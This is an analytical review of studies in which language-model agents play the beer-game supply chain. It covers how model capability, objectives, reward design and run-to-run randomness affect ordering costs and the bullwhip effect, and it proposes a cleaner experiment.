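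General rankings would not have predicted this order. *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the previous version of Opus scored 63 on the firm's intelligence index and the previous Terra scored 57. On a later version of the index, Opus 5 also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, by 51 to 47. These scores come from earlier releases running at maximum reasoning effort, whereas Joo and colleagues set the effort to low. At that setting, Opus used an average of 146 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per reply and Terra only 51, so the test measured fairly quick decisions. The models might rank differently with more time to reason.

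The ranking held up within the study. The models that ordered well in calm weather also coped better with typhoon warnings, as one would expect if ordering skill were a fairly stable trait of a model. The warnings raised expected cost by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, but only the rises for Opus and Sonnet are clearly distinguishable from zero, and there were only ten demand paths.

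The two games are similar enough that their costs per period give a rough check on how good the older models were. The fixed-target rule cost 14.8 a day and Terra 15.5. The reasoning teams of Jiang and colleagues cost between 24 and 28 per period on their own, and a little over 20 with stock and backlog data shared. Working off the opening stock takes up a larger share of a shorter game, which explains some of the difference. Even so, "near-optimal" looks like a generous description of the older models. Opus 5.5, at 21.3 a day, did no better than the older reasoning models with shared data, even though it was given the range of demand. Terra's low cost can't be attributed to a better model alone, because its agents had fuller information and a clearer goal than R1 and GPT-5 had.

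Amar tested smaller reasoning models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and got much worse results. Each model ran all four companies for 12 periods, with and without a fire at the supplier's plant. Retailers' orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand. In five of the six combinations of model and condition, the whole chain scored lower than it did under simple scripted rules.

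Much of the trouble came from ordering in batches. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then placed several large orders. One Luna retailer's orders ran 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12, 0, while customers bought about 12 units each period. Orders carried no fixed charge, so the retailer gained nothing by bunching them. The agents' written reasons suggest that they tracked the goods on their way but let stock run down and then reordered in bursts.

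Most of Amar's comparisons between models are fragile because they use only three demand sequences, and repeating a game with the same demand sometimes changed a company's order variance more than tenfold. One of the results that held up in a rerun is that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced wider swings at every company than the moving-target rule, which takes a few lines of code.

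## The view that the objective matters most

The structural and capability views both treat a better agent as one that orders better, regardless of whose costs its orders reduce. On a third view, the outcome depends on whose costs the agent tries to reduce. An agent that tries to lower total cost helps the chain more as its skill grows. An agent that tries to lower its own local cost also improves with skill, but some of the ways to save money at one stage push costs onto the neighbours. If so, the problem in Jiang and colleagues' experiment was the upgraded wholesaler's objective, which it pursued well.

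This argument has long been made about firms. *Supply Chain Coordination with Contracts* (Cachon, 2003) reviews models in which every firm has the information to work out what would be best for the chain and is able to do it. The firms still do something else because what is best for the chain is not best for them, so the loss in these models comes from the firms' objectives rather than from ignorance or incompetence.

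### A supplier that gets better at serving itself

Suppose a supplier has to decide how much to stock before receiving its only order, which is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 0 to 8. As in the beer game, each unit left over costs the supplier 0.5 and each unit it fails to deliver costs it 1.0. Each missing unit also costs the customer 1.0, because the customer has to keep its own buyer waiting.

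A cautious agent stocks 7. Orders of 0 to 7 leave surpluses of 7 down to 0, which add up to 28 units over the nine possible orders. An order of 8 causes a shortage of one unit.

Local cost = 0.5 × 28/9 + 1.0 × 1/9 = 1.67

Total cost = 1.67 + 1.0 × 1/9 = 1.78

A better optimiser stocks 5. The surpluses now add up to 15 units, and orders of 6, 7 and 8 cause shortages of 1, 2 and 3 units, or 6 in all.

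Local cost = 0.5 × 15/9 + 1.0 × 6/9 = 1.50

Total cost = 1.50 + 1.0 × 6/9 = 2.17

The better agent saves the supplier 0.17 and costs the pair 0.39.

| Stock | Average surplus | Average shortage | Local cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 7 | 3.11 | 0.11 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

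Stocks of 5 and 6 give the supplier the same local cost, so it has no reason of its own to prefer either. But the pair's cost is 22% above the minimum at a stock of 5 and only 3% above it at 6.

The result also depends on which mistake the weaker agent was making. An agent that stocks 4, the average order, has the same local cost as the cautious one. Upgrading it to a stock of 5 saves the supplier 0.17 and the pair 0.61. Making a self-interested agent more skilled does harm here only when it removes a mistake that happened to help the customer.

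The damage can be much larger in a longer chain. If the supplier has three stages below it instead of one, and all three run short whenever it does, the total cost is 2.00 with a stock of 7 and 3.50 with a stock of 5. The supplier still saves only 0.17.

This illustration covers only one period, so it leaves out the backlog that carries over to the next, and it does not let the customer protect itself by holding more stock. Cost shifting through shortages could explain what Jiang and colleagues found, but they did not measure it. The explanation holds only if the ordinary models kept more stock than the reasoning models that replaced them, or at least delivered more reliably. Researchers could check this in the records of the games.

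### Best for each firm, costly for both

The problem remains when the customer can respond. In *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* (Cachon and Zipkin, 1999), a supplier and a retailer face random demand and fixed shipping times. Both pay to hold stock, and both may pay a penalty when consumers have to wait. Each firm sets its own order-up-to target to minimise its own cost. There is nearly always exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of targets from which neither firm can lower its cost by changing its own target alone. This pair differs from the one with the lowest total cost. Both firms already optimise perfectly, so making either of them more capable would not close this gap in cost.

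Cachon and Zipkin found that competition raises total cost by a fraction of a percent in some settings and by a huge amount in others. In *Stock Wars* (Cachon, 2001), which has one supplier and several retailers, the lowest-cost policies are sometimes an equilibrium, and in those cases self-interest adds no cost. The theory therefore supports the claim that the objective can matter, but gives much less support to the claim that it matters most. Nobody has calculated the loss for the version of the beer game that Jiang and colleagues used.

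Cachon and Zipkin also show that simple payments between the two firms can make the lowest-cost targets an equilibrium. In the stocking example, it would be enough for the supplier to pay the customer a fine of 1.0 per missing unit. The supplier would then bear the whole cost of a shortage and would stock 7. Its expected cost would rise from 1.50 to 1.78, while the customer's would fall from 0.67 to zero. If the customer also paid the supplier a fixed fee of, for example, 0.40, both would be better off than before, even though neither had become better at managing stock.

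Self-interest can hurt the stage above as well as the stage below. *The governing dynamics of supply chains* (Hosoda and Disney, 2006) studies two stages that both forecast as accurately as possible, and shows that ordering policies that are optimal for each stage do not minimise total cost. It then considers altruistic behaviour, in which one stage accepts a higher local cost to lower the total. That stage uses a proportional controller, a rule under which it closes only part of the gap between its target and its current position each time it orders.

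A simplified calculation shows why this can lower costs. It assumes that customer demand is independent from period to period, that each stage needs enough stock to cover three periods, and that both stages have the same unit costs and hold the best possible safety stock. It leaves out the effect of the supplier's shortages on the retailer. A self-interested retailer orders exactly what customers took, while an altruistic one orders only half of the shortfall in its stock each period.

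- **Retailer's orders:** their variance falls to a third of the variance of customer demand.
- **Retailer's stock:** its variance rises from 3 times the variance of one period's demand to 3.33 times. Cost moves with the standard deviation, so the retailer pays about 5% more.
- **Supplier's stock:** its variance falls from 3 to 1.58, provided that the supplier knows the retailer's rule and forecasts accordingly. The supplier pays about 27% less.

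Together they save about 11%. In a hypothetical reverse case, the retailer's ordinary agent orders sluggishly by default, not to help its partner, and a stronger agent replaces it and minimises its own cost. The retailer then saves 5%, but the pair's cost rises by 12%.

In Jiang and colleagues' games, this can't have happened at the retailer, the only stage where an upgrade helped, but it could have happened further up the chain, where upgrades raised order variance. The calculation also shows that even a well-intentioned retailer has to know something about its supplier's costs and delays to judge how far to smooth its orders. *The value of coordination in a two-echelon supply chain* (Disney, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2008) examines a coordination scheme in which the two firms share their ordering rules, lead times and demand patterns for this sort of tuning.

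Economists explain the pattern in these examples with the theory of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. The cautious supplier ignored its customer's costs and also stocked too much for its own good. The overstocking made up for the first fault, so correcting it alone left the pair worse off. The theory establishes only that a partial improvement can do harm. Whether it does depends on the particular case, as the agent that stocked 4 shows.

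### A learning agent among imperfect teammates

Researchers faced the problem of the objective in the beer game before language models were used to play it. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) put a learning program in charge of one stage and left the other three to fixed formulas. The program used a deep Q-network, a neural network that learned by trial and error to estimate the long-run cost of each possible order from what the program had seen in recent periods. The program then placed the order with the lowest estimated cost.

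They use an extreme case to explain why such a program shouldn't simply minimise its own cost. In a common version of the game, only the retailer pays for shortages. A wholesaler pays for every unit it holds but nothing for units it fails to deliver, so its best policy is to order zero in every period. A program that got better at minimising the wholesaler's cost would therefore deliver fewer goods down the chain.

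Their solution was to mix the team's costs into the agent's training. After each practice game, the program went back over the agent's record and added the same amount to the cost of every period:

added cost = (β / 3) × (team's average cost per period − agent's own average cost per period)

The bracket contains the costs of the other three stages. With β at 0 the agent minimises its local cost, and with β at 3 its costs over the whole game add up to the total cost. One set of tests used values from 5 to 200, which weight the other stages' costs more heavily than the agent's own. No single value suited every stage. When β was very small the agent learned to lower its own costs, and when it was very large the agent neglected them to lower everyone else's.

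Some tests used teammates that followed Sterman's formula, which imitates how his human players ordered. The average cost was 45.13 when all four stages used the formula. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues then replaced the formula at one stage with either an order-up-to rule that had a fixed target or the learning agent.

| Stage replaced | Total cost with fixed-target rule | Total cost with learning agent |
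|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.52 | 35.14 |
| Wholesaler | 33.27 | 25.72 |
| Distributor | 33.04 | 18.25 |
| Factory | 31.52 | 6.64 |

The difference is clearest at the factory. The fixed-target rule cut the factory's own cost from 12.60 to 0.07, but the other three stages' combined cost barely fell, from 32.53 to 31.45. The learning agent cut the factory's cost to zero and the other stages' combined cost to 6.64, so upgrading a single stage well upstream greatly reduced costs across the whole chain.

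In this version the upper stages pay for stock but never for shortages, so the distributor's cost of about 10 came entirely from the stock it held. The learning factory most likely reduced that cost by sending fewer goods. A lean supplier hurts its customer in the stocking example, but here one seems to have helped three overstocked customers. An agent that holds back goods is therefore not necessarily selfish, because the effect depends on whether the stages below have too much stock or too little.

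The learning agent kept its advantage in a version with the same customer demand and unit costs as Jiang and colleagues' game. When its teammates used Sterman's formula, its team's costs were 11% to 38% lower than those of a team with a fixed-target rule at the same stage. But when the teammates ordered at random, its team's costs were 3% to 11% higher, presumably because there was little in the teammates' behaviour to learn.

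The learning agent also lost its advantage when the other three stages used fixed-target rules. Its teams then cost about 13% more on average than a team that used such rules at every stage. The best rule for one stage therefore depends on how well the other stages are run, which is another example of the second-best problem.

Not all of this can be credited to the objective. The learning agent had up to 60,000 practice games with the same kind of teammates, while the fixed-target rule could not adapt. The language models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were strong general reasoners, but they had no practice before playing a 20-period game with unfamiliar neighbours. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues also trained only one agent at a time, so their results don't show what happens when several agents learn together.

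### Training for one stage or for the whole chain

Long and colleagues did train several agents together, and used language models. They started from Qwen-3 4B, the small model that had the lowest costs in their 25-week games, and trained it further on simulated supply chains. At each step, the program played a group of complete games with the current version of the model and scored each order against its counterparts in the other games:

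advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The reward was the negative of cost, so a lower cost gave a higher reward. The program then adjusted the model to make orders with a positive advantage more likely. Demand was random in the practice games but followed Sterman's step from 4 to 8 in the test, so the model could not do well by memorising the test.

In the system-wide version, a single model learned from the experience of all four stages. A separate copy then ran each stage using only that stage's data. Training cut the mean total cost by 40%, from 1,585 to 952, and the highest total cost among the 30 test runs fell from 2,847 to 1,353.

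In the local version, Long and colleagues trained four separate models, one per stage, each using only its own stage's holding and backlog costs. Teams of these models had a higher mean cost than teams running the untrained model.

This appears to strongly support the view that the objective matters most. Total cost is the sum of the four local costs, so if the total rose, at least one stage's local cost must have risen, even though the agent there was trained to lower it. Four agents that push costs onto one another could cause such an increase.

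Four agents that failed to learn could also produce this result. Each model trained alongside three others that were also changing, so a response that worked early in training might no longer work later. Long and colleagues write that separate training fails to converge to an effective policy. Large, erratic orders persisted after this training, which looks more like poor learning than skilful selfishness.

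The rewards are a more serious complication. Long and colleagues tried four reward designs for the shared model, counting the cost of either the whole chain or the agent's own stage, over either the whole game or only the weeks from the order onwards. The best results, including the 952, came from rewarding each order by the later costs of its own stage. The successful shared model and the unsuccessful separate models therefore both learned from local costs.

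| | Reward based on own stage's cost | Reward based on total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 952 | weaker results |
| Four separate models | worse than no training (1,585) | not tried |

The 952 result differs from the failed local training in that one model learned from all four stages at once. The comparison provides little evidence about a shared reward, and without the missing combination it can't separate the effects of shared learning and shared reward.

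Long and colleagues argue that pooling experience across stages lets the model learn how an order at one stage affects the rest of the chain. If so, it must learn this indirectly, because when each stage is rewarded only on its own costs, the wholesaler's order is never penalized for a cost that the factory pays. There are simpler explanations. A shared model gets four times as much experience from each game. If it learns to order more steadily, every stage does so at once, so each stage trains alongside equally steady neighbours. Games with steady orders are also probably cheap for every stage, in which case a stage's own cost is a fair proxy for total cost during training.

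The weaker results with a whole-chain reward are also weak evidence against the view that the objective matters most, because the right objective can be harder to learn from than a narrower one. A single score for the chain doesn't separate one agent's decisions from another's. If the factory places an absurd order in week 10, a sensible order by the retailer in the same week gets a bad score too.

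Both learning programs that Jiang and colleagues trained as a comparison produced a bullwhip effect. Both earned a reward based on each stage's profit, meaning sales revenue minus the costs of ordering, backlog and stock. One also used information about the whole chain during training, but this did not prevent the effect while the reward stayed local. However, the researchers examined orders rather than costs, and they did not test a shared reward.

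### When agents already share a goal

A common goal is not enough to make a team do well. Sterman's players competed for the lowest total cost but did far worse than his tuned rule. Joo and colleagues also gave their agents a common goal, and those teams' costs ranged from 4% to 77% above those of a fixed-target rule. These gaps left plenty of room for skill to affect costs even when the goal was the same.

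The uniform upgrades are also hard for this view to explain. When Jiang and colleagues replaced all four ordinary agents, total cost fell in both model families, even though the agents' instructions stayed the same. Self-interest may have limited the improvement, but it didn't prevent it. The objective view is most plausible for single upgrades, where one agent becomes better at serving itself and the others can't do the same.

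A separate difficulty is how a language model interprets its goal. Long and colleagues print an instruction that tells each agent to "minimize your total supply chain costs", which could mean the agent's own costs or everyone's. They also tried a more specific instruction, to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs. It didn't specify whose costs to count either, but it changed the results a good deal.

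| Model | Total cost, original wording | Total cost, specific wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,758 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 1,236 |

Costs rose 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for the Qwen model, which is hard to reconcile with Long and colleagues' description of the effect on the more advanced models as negligible. Costs vary a lot between runs, so part of these increases may be due to chance. Still, a sentence about the goal can evidently raise or lower costs by as much as some changes of model do.

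A direct test would be to upgrade one agent, tell it to minimise total cost, and give it data only from its own stage. Jiang and colleagues came close to this in the games where they asked agents for globally optimal decisions, but those agents could also see stock and backlog at every stage.

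## Whether a single upgrade really hurts, and at which stage

All three views try to explain why one better agent made the whole chain more expensive, but the evidence that it did is weaker than these explanations might suggest. Jiang and colleagues show the result only in charts without printed values, and they report no significance test comparing a team with one reasoning agent to the team of four ordinary agents.

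The reported tests measure other things, such as whether order variance grows along the chain within each team. Variance could grow this way in a mixed team that still costs less than the ordinary team.

### What the charts can support

Total cost rose after all six upgrades upstream of the retailer, three in each model family. If upgrades made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin toss, the chance of six rises would be 1 in 64.

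But the comparisons are not independent, because the three mixed teams in each family are all compared with the same ordinary team. If the four teams in a family differ only by luck, the ordinary team has a one in four chance of being the cheapest, which would make all three upgrades look harmful. The chance of this happening in both families is one in sixteen, or about 6%.

The upgraded stage's own cost also fell each time, which makes pure luck a less believable explanation. But Jiang and colleagues did not set out to test for this harm, so it needs stronger evidence than an effect they had predicted. Their three hypotheses concerned the bullwhip effect under known demand, the benefit of sharing inventory data, and neglect of the supply line.

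The uniform upgrades saved 35% in the DeepSeek teams and 12% in the GPT teams, or about 9% and 3% per agent. These averages give a rough idea of how much one agent might matter. If a single upgrade changes total cost by similar amounts, up or down, the experiment has to detect small differences between noisy averages.

Jiang and colleagues presented an early version of the study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The three-page abstract followed in May 2026 and the full paper in July. Neither includes the missing values, and the full paper has no link to code or game records.

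The code would show whether the program uses the printed shipment formula, under which goods that clear a backlog are never delivered. Suppose the wholesaler owes the retailer 5 cases from earlier, 8 cases arrive, and the retailer's latest order is for 4. In a normal beer game, the wholesaler ships all 8 and still owes 1. Under the printed formula, it ships only 3, and the 5 cases that clear its backlog never reach the retailer. If the program worked this way, every shortage upstream would permanently deprive the stages below of goods, and an agent that kept less stock would do far more damage than in the ordinary game. The error may be only in the paper, but nobody outside the group can check.

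No one seems to have independently repeated the single upgrade. Long and colleagues, Joo and colleagues, Amar, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* each used the same model at every stage. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* also gives some reason for caution about results of this kind, because sharing inventory data in its games significantly reduced order variance for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini but not for the other models.

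### Two upgrades in a weaker chain

If the harm is real, total cost rises with the first upgrade and is well below its starting point by the fourth, so it must start to fall somewhere in between. The only experiment with an intermediate number of upgrades comes from the same group. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with four agents running on Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, and replaced two of them with stronger models. Order variance fell close to that of a team with Qwen 2.5-32B at all four stages.

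This looks like the opposite of the main finding, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Main experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1-8B |
| Replacement | DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 or Qwen 2.5-32B |
| Agents replaced | one | two |
| What the new agents saw | their own stage | also data from each other's stage |
| Results reported | order variance and cost | order variance |

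Any of these differences could explain the contrast. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the stronger models here, is an updated version of the weaker model in the main experiment, so the Llama chain had much more room to improve. The two new agents also shared data, which reduces order variance even without an upgrade.

The evidence for the Llama result is no stronger than the evidence for the main finding. Jiang and colleagues again show the comparison only in a chart, without a statistical test or cost figures. The gap between the all-Qwen and all-Llama teams was also not very large. When two neighbouring agents shared data, the tests that found a difference between those teams gave p-values between 0.004 and 0.045. A mixed team's results could therefore be close to the all-Qwen team's without being far from the all-Llama team's.

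The Llama experiment therefore does not refute the harm, but it is evidence against the broader claim that a minority of stronger agents always destabilizes a chain. A test with two upgraded agents and no shared data would be a more useful comparison, but nobody has reported one yet.

### Why the same game gives different results

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so repeating a game with the same agents and the same demand can produce quite different orders. Long and colleagues measured this variation over 30 runs of their 25-week game.

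| Model at all four stages | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Share of mean | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 1,772 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 2,103 | 52% | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 406 | 26% | 2,847 |

Long and colleagues also compared the orders that the same stage placed in the same week of different runs. In the Qwen games, retailers' orders barely differed between runs, wholesalers' differed more, and distributors' and factories' differed most. The differences grew as the weeks passed, because an order a few cases larger changes the agent's stock, which changes its later orders and those of the stages above. They call this growth the agent bullwhip.

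Amar's reruns show the same pattern. Amar twice ran the games in which a fire hits the supplier's plant, using GPT-6 Luna and the same three demand sequences each time. No calls failed. The table gives the variance of each company's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, for the first run and then the second.

| Company | Sequence 1 | Sequence 2 | Sequence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 11.0, then 13.6 | 6.3, then 8.5 | 14.2, then 14.3 |
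| Distributor | 10.5, then 65.2 | 5.9, then 36.6 | 14.2, then 13.7 |
| Factory | 88.6, then 132.6 | 6.9, then 113.4 | 83.1, then 52.2 |
| Supplier | 8.0, then 134.2 | 6.6, then 94.2 | 94.2, then 28.0 |

Variation this large can create or hide a difference between two conditions. In Amar's second round, the fire appeared to raise the factory's multiple from 17.1 to 99.4. In the first round, the multiple was 63.6 without a fire and 59.5 with one, although failed calls affected some of the games without a fire. A comparison between an ordinary team and a mixed team could mislead in the same way.

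Long and colleagues measure how much one stage's order in a given week varies across many games, rather than across the weeks of one game. They split this variance into a part due to demand and a part due to the agents' decisions.

total variance = variance of the average order between demand paths + average variance between runs on the same path

Suppose a factory's order in week 10 is 4 or 8 on one demand path and 10 or 14 on another, all equally likely. The path averages, 6 and 12, are each 3 away from the overall average, so the demand part of the variance is 3², or 9. On either path, the order is 2 away from that path's average, so the decision part is 2², or 4. The total variance is 13.

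To isolate the effect of the agents' decisions, Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units a week in every run. An agent ordering up to a fixed target would soon order 4 units every week. The language models' orders still differed widely between runs, and the differences again grew upstream and over time.

A common remedy for random errors is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per order and then with 100, but runs still differed substantially. Taking the median instead gave similar results. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering rule, so extra answers only repeat the same poor reasoning.

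That can't be the whole explanation, because demand and starting stock never changed, so a poor rule applied consistently would produce the same poor game every time. For the runs to diverge, the vote must sometimes come out differently on an identical prompt, even with 100 answers. This could happen if a model's answers cluster around two very different orders. If about half the answers are 0 and half are 18, each order has a roughly equal chance of winning, and the chain then enlarges the difference. Amar's agents did alternate between ordering nothing and ordering in batches, but Long and colleagues do not report how their 100 answers were spread.

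Task-specific training worked better than voting. It cut run-to-run variation in cost from 26% of the mean to 13% in Long and colleagues' shared Qwen model.

### What 32 games per team can detect

Run-to-run variation limits how small a difference an experiment can find. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two teams that each play n separate games, the smallest difference that meets this standard is about

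2.8 × standard deviation × √(2/n)

With 32 games per team, the square root is 0.25, so the difference must be at least 0.7 standard deviations. The table shows this minimum for three levels of variation from Long and colleagues' games. The lowest, 13%, comes from GPT-4o mini in the 20-week version.

| Standard deviation, share of mean cost | Detectable difference with 32 games | Games per team to detect a 10% difference |
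|---|---|---|
| 13% | 9% | 27 |
| 26% | 18% | 107 |
| 45% | 32% | 318 |

The ordinary DeepSeek team had a total cost of 751. If costs varied by 26% between games, Jiang and colleagues could reliably detect a rise of at least about 137. If they varied by 45%, the rise would have to be at least about 237. A rise of 9%, the average effect per agent in the uniform DeepSeek upgrade, would be only 66. Jiang and colleagues would have a good chance of detecting it only if their games varied as little as the steadiest ones in the table.

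This estimate is rough because the spreads come from a different setup. Long and colleagues used other models and repeated a single demand path, so their spreads reflect only variation in the agents' decisions. Jiang and colleagues drew demand at random, which adds variation unless every team faced the same draws. On the other hand, their models may have been more consistent than the ones in the table. If Jiang and colleagues published the standard deviation of their costs, this estimate would be unnecessary.

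Jiang and colleagues do report the spread for order variance, and it is wide. In the ordinary DeepSeek team, order variance averaged 39.4 with a standard deviation of 65.1. The median was only 18.7, so a few extreme games pull up the average. If each team supplies 128 independent measurements, one for each stage in each game, a comparison of averages could reliably detect only a change of about 58% or more. Even the uniform upgrade, which cut the average to 29.4, made a difference of only about 1.2 standard errors. A rank-based test would be less sensitive to the extreme games, but stages in the same game influence one another, so there are effectively fewer than 128 independent measurements.

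None of this shows that single upgrades are harmless, because a weak experiment can just as easily miss a real rise as produce a false one.

### Why a steadier retailer helps most

The exception at the retailer has a fairly simple explanation, though the harm at other stages remains uncertain. In Long and colleagues' linear model, the chain amplifies random variation in an agent's decisions just as it amplifies changes in demand. An agent that sets its target one case too high orders one extra case in that period and one fewer in the next. Random variation in the target with variance σ² therefore adds 2σ² to the variance of the agent's orders. Each stage above multiplies this added variance by at least G, the variance gain per stage.

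By the time orders leave the factory, the decision part of their variance is at least

2 × (G³ × retailer's σ² + G² × wholesaler's σ² + G × distributor's σ² + factory's σ²)

With the earlier value of G = 2.6 and the same σ² at every stage, the four sources have very different weights.

| Source of the random variation | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 17.6 | 63% |
| Wholesaler | 6.8 | 24% |
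| Distributor | 2.6 | 9% |
| Factory | 1.0 | 4% |

A perfectly consistent retailer would remove 63% of this total, compared with 4% for a perfectly consistent factory. These are shares of a lower bound, but an exact calculation for the linear rule gives almost the same figures, 65% and 3%. They fit the result in the GPT team, where the benefit of a reasoning retailer appeared mainly at the factory.

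The calculation does not explain the harm from upgrades further up the chain, because in this model a more consistent agent reduces order swings at any stage. An upgrade does harm only if it makes the agent react more strongly to incoming orders, like the quick wholesaler in the earlier example. Even if that wholesaler were perfectly consistent, its faster forecasts would raise its variance gain from 2.6 to 7 and the sum of the weights from 27.9 to 50.9. Jiang and colleagues used regressions to estimate how strongly agents respond to incoming orders, but they do not report the estimates.

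A stronger reaction still can't explain the harm from a better factory agent, because that harm has to travel down the chain through deliveries. The linear model leaves out shortages, so each stage affects only the stages above it. In the game, disturbances can also grow on the way down. Joo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the factory's capacity dropped at random and some human players overreacted, so order swings grew towards the retailer, the reverse of the usual pattern. The linear model can't produce that pattern and doesn't calculate costs, so it can't test the claim that a better factory agent raises total cost.

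### An experiment that would settle it

The basic comparison needs five teams. One has four ordinary agents, and each of the others has a single upgraded agent at a different stage. All five should face the same demand sequences, so that differences in demand don't affect the comparison. Joo and colleagues used the same demand sequences with and without typhoon warnings to measure the warnings' effect. Ten sequences were enough to show that warnings raised the cost of the Opus 5.5 chain, by about 7%, because its cost rose on all ten.

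They also had the program reuse an agent's recorded answer whenever the agent received a prompt it had already answered on the same demand sequence. In a test of single upgrades, the three ordinary agents would then order exactly as they did in the all-ordinary team until the new agent's orders or deliveries changed what they saw. After that, random variation in the agents' answers could again make the teams differ. Each demand sequence therefore needs several runs, which would also show how much of the variation comes from demand and how much from the agents' decisions.

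A sixth team should replace one agent's model with a different non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4.1 in a DeepSeek-V3 chain. If that raised total cost as much as a reasoning model did, the increase would come from mixing models rather than from better reasoning.

The researchers should name total cost as the main outcome in advance, account for testing four stages, and record backlog and deliveries at every stage. If total cost and backlog downstream of the upgraded agent both rose, shortages would be the likely cause. Wider order swings upstream, with deliveries unchanged, would point to distorted orders instead.

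Such an experiment is affordable. If six teams each played 318 games, the largest number in the power table, with 20 periods per game, they would place about 153,000 orders. Amar paid less than $1 for a pilot with at least 864 model decisions, and at that rate the 153,000 orders would cost less than $180. Larger reasoning models would cost much more. The game would not have to be built, because Joo and colleagues have released their simulator and prompts.

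## Whether stronger reasoners count the goods already on order

If upgrading one agent's reasoning does make the chain more expensive, the cause must lie in how that agent orders. Jiang and colleagues propose neglect of the supply line, the goods already on order, as the main candidate.

Sterman measured this lapse in his beer-game players and compares it to ordering in a restaurant. A diner who considers only their hunger will order another meal each time the waiter passes until the first plate arrives, by which time several more meals are on the way.

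### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman assumed that players start from the demand they expect and then adjust for what they have and what they have ordered:

order = expected demand + r × [(target stock − stock) + c × (target supply line − supply line)]

Stock here means goods on hand minus backlog, and an order can't fall below zero. The number r is the share of a gap that the player tries to close in one period, so a high r means a decisive player. The number c is the share of the supply line that the player counts. The player counts a case on its way as much as a case on the shelf when c = 1, and ignores it until it arrives when c = 0.

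He fitted the rule to each of the 44 players in his eleven teams by finding the values that best reproduced that player's orders. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variance in a player's orders. The average r was 0.26 and the average c was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. In simulations where all four stages used the same values, costs were lowest when r and c were both 1.

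As a check, Sterman replayed the games with the fitted rules in place of the people. Costs were about 5% lower than in the real games, mainly because the rules were consistent from week to week. The players' poor results therefore came largely from habits that the rules describe.

Of the two factory players described earlier, the one at Grizzly had an r of 0.65 and a c of 0, and their stock peaked at 69 cases. The steadier player, at Suds, had an r of 0.35 and a c of about 1.

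### One stage, three ways of ordering

An example with a single stage shows why r and c have to be considered together. Suppose each order arrives two periods after the stage places it. The stage holds its target stock of 12, and demand has been 4 for a long time. Demand then rises to 8, and the stage correctly expects it to stay there. Its target supply line is now 8, because one earlier order is still in transit whenever it places a new one.

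| Agent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, forgetful (r = 0.25, c = 0) | 9 | 10 | 9.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Decisive, forgetful (r = 1, c = 0) | 12 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Decisive, counts everything (r = 1, c = 1) | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In period 1, 4 cases arrive and 8 leave, so stock falls from 12 to 8. The decisive, forgetful agent orders 8 for demand and 4 to close the gap. In period 2, stock falls to 4 because that order is still on its way. The agent now sees a gap of 8 and orders 16, covering part of the same shortage twice. By period 5 it has 20 cases and orders nothing. The cycle repeats every six periods without fading.

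The agent that counts everything orders 16 cases at once: 8 for demand, 4 for the gap in stock, and 4 because it has only 4 cases on order when it should have 8. In period 2 its stock is also 4, but it has 16 cases on order, 8 more than its target. This surplus cancels the gap in stock, so it orders only the 8 cases needed to meet demand and keeps ordering 8 each period.

A short derivation gives the general pattern. When this stage's orders cycle, each period multiplies the size of the swing by

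√(r × (1 − c))

With r = 1 and c = 0 the factor is 1, so the swing never fades. If the same agent counted half its supply line, the factor would be 0.71 and the swing would fade within a few periods. The slow agent in the table also ignores its whole supply line, but it reacts so gently that its orders never cycle. Greater decisiveness therefore makes this stage unstable only when the agent neglects its supply line.

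The longer goods take to arrive, the more dangerous it is to ignore those already on order. If goods took four periods to arrive, as they do at most stages of the beer game, an agent that completely ignored outstanding orders would cycle without end once r reached about 0.45.

An agent that counts the supply line can still mislead its supplier, though. When demand rose by 4, the agent in the last row raised its order by 12, to 16, for one period. A supplier that mistook that order for lasting demand would build up far too much stock.

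### What the regression can detect

Nobody can see r and c inside a language model, so Jiang and colleagues estimated its ordering habits from the orders it placed. They used a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. Here it predicted the agent's orders from its previous stock, the orders and goods it had just received, its total outstanding orders, and the time.

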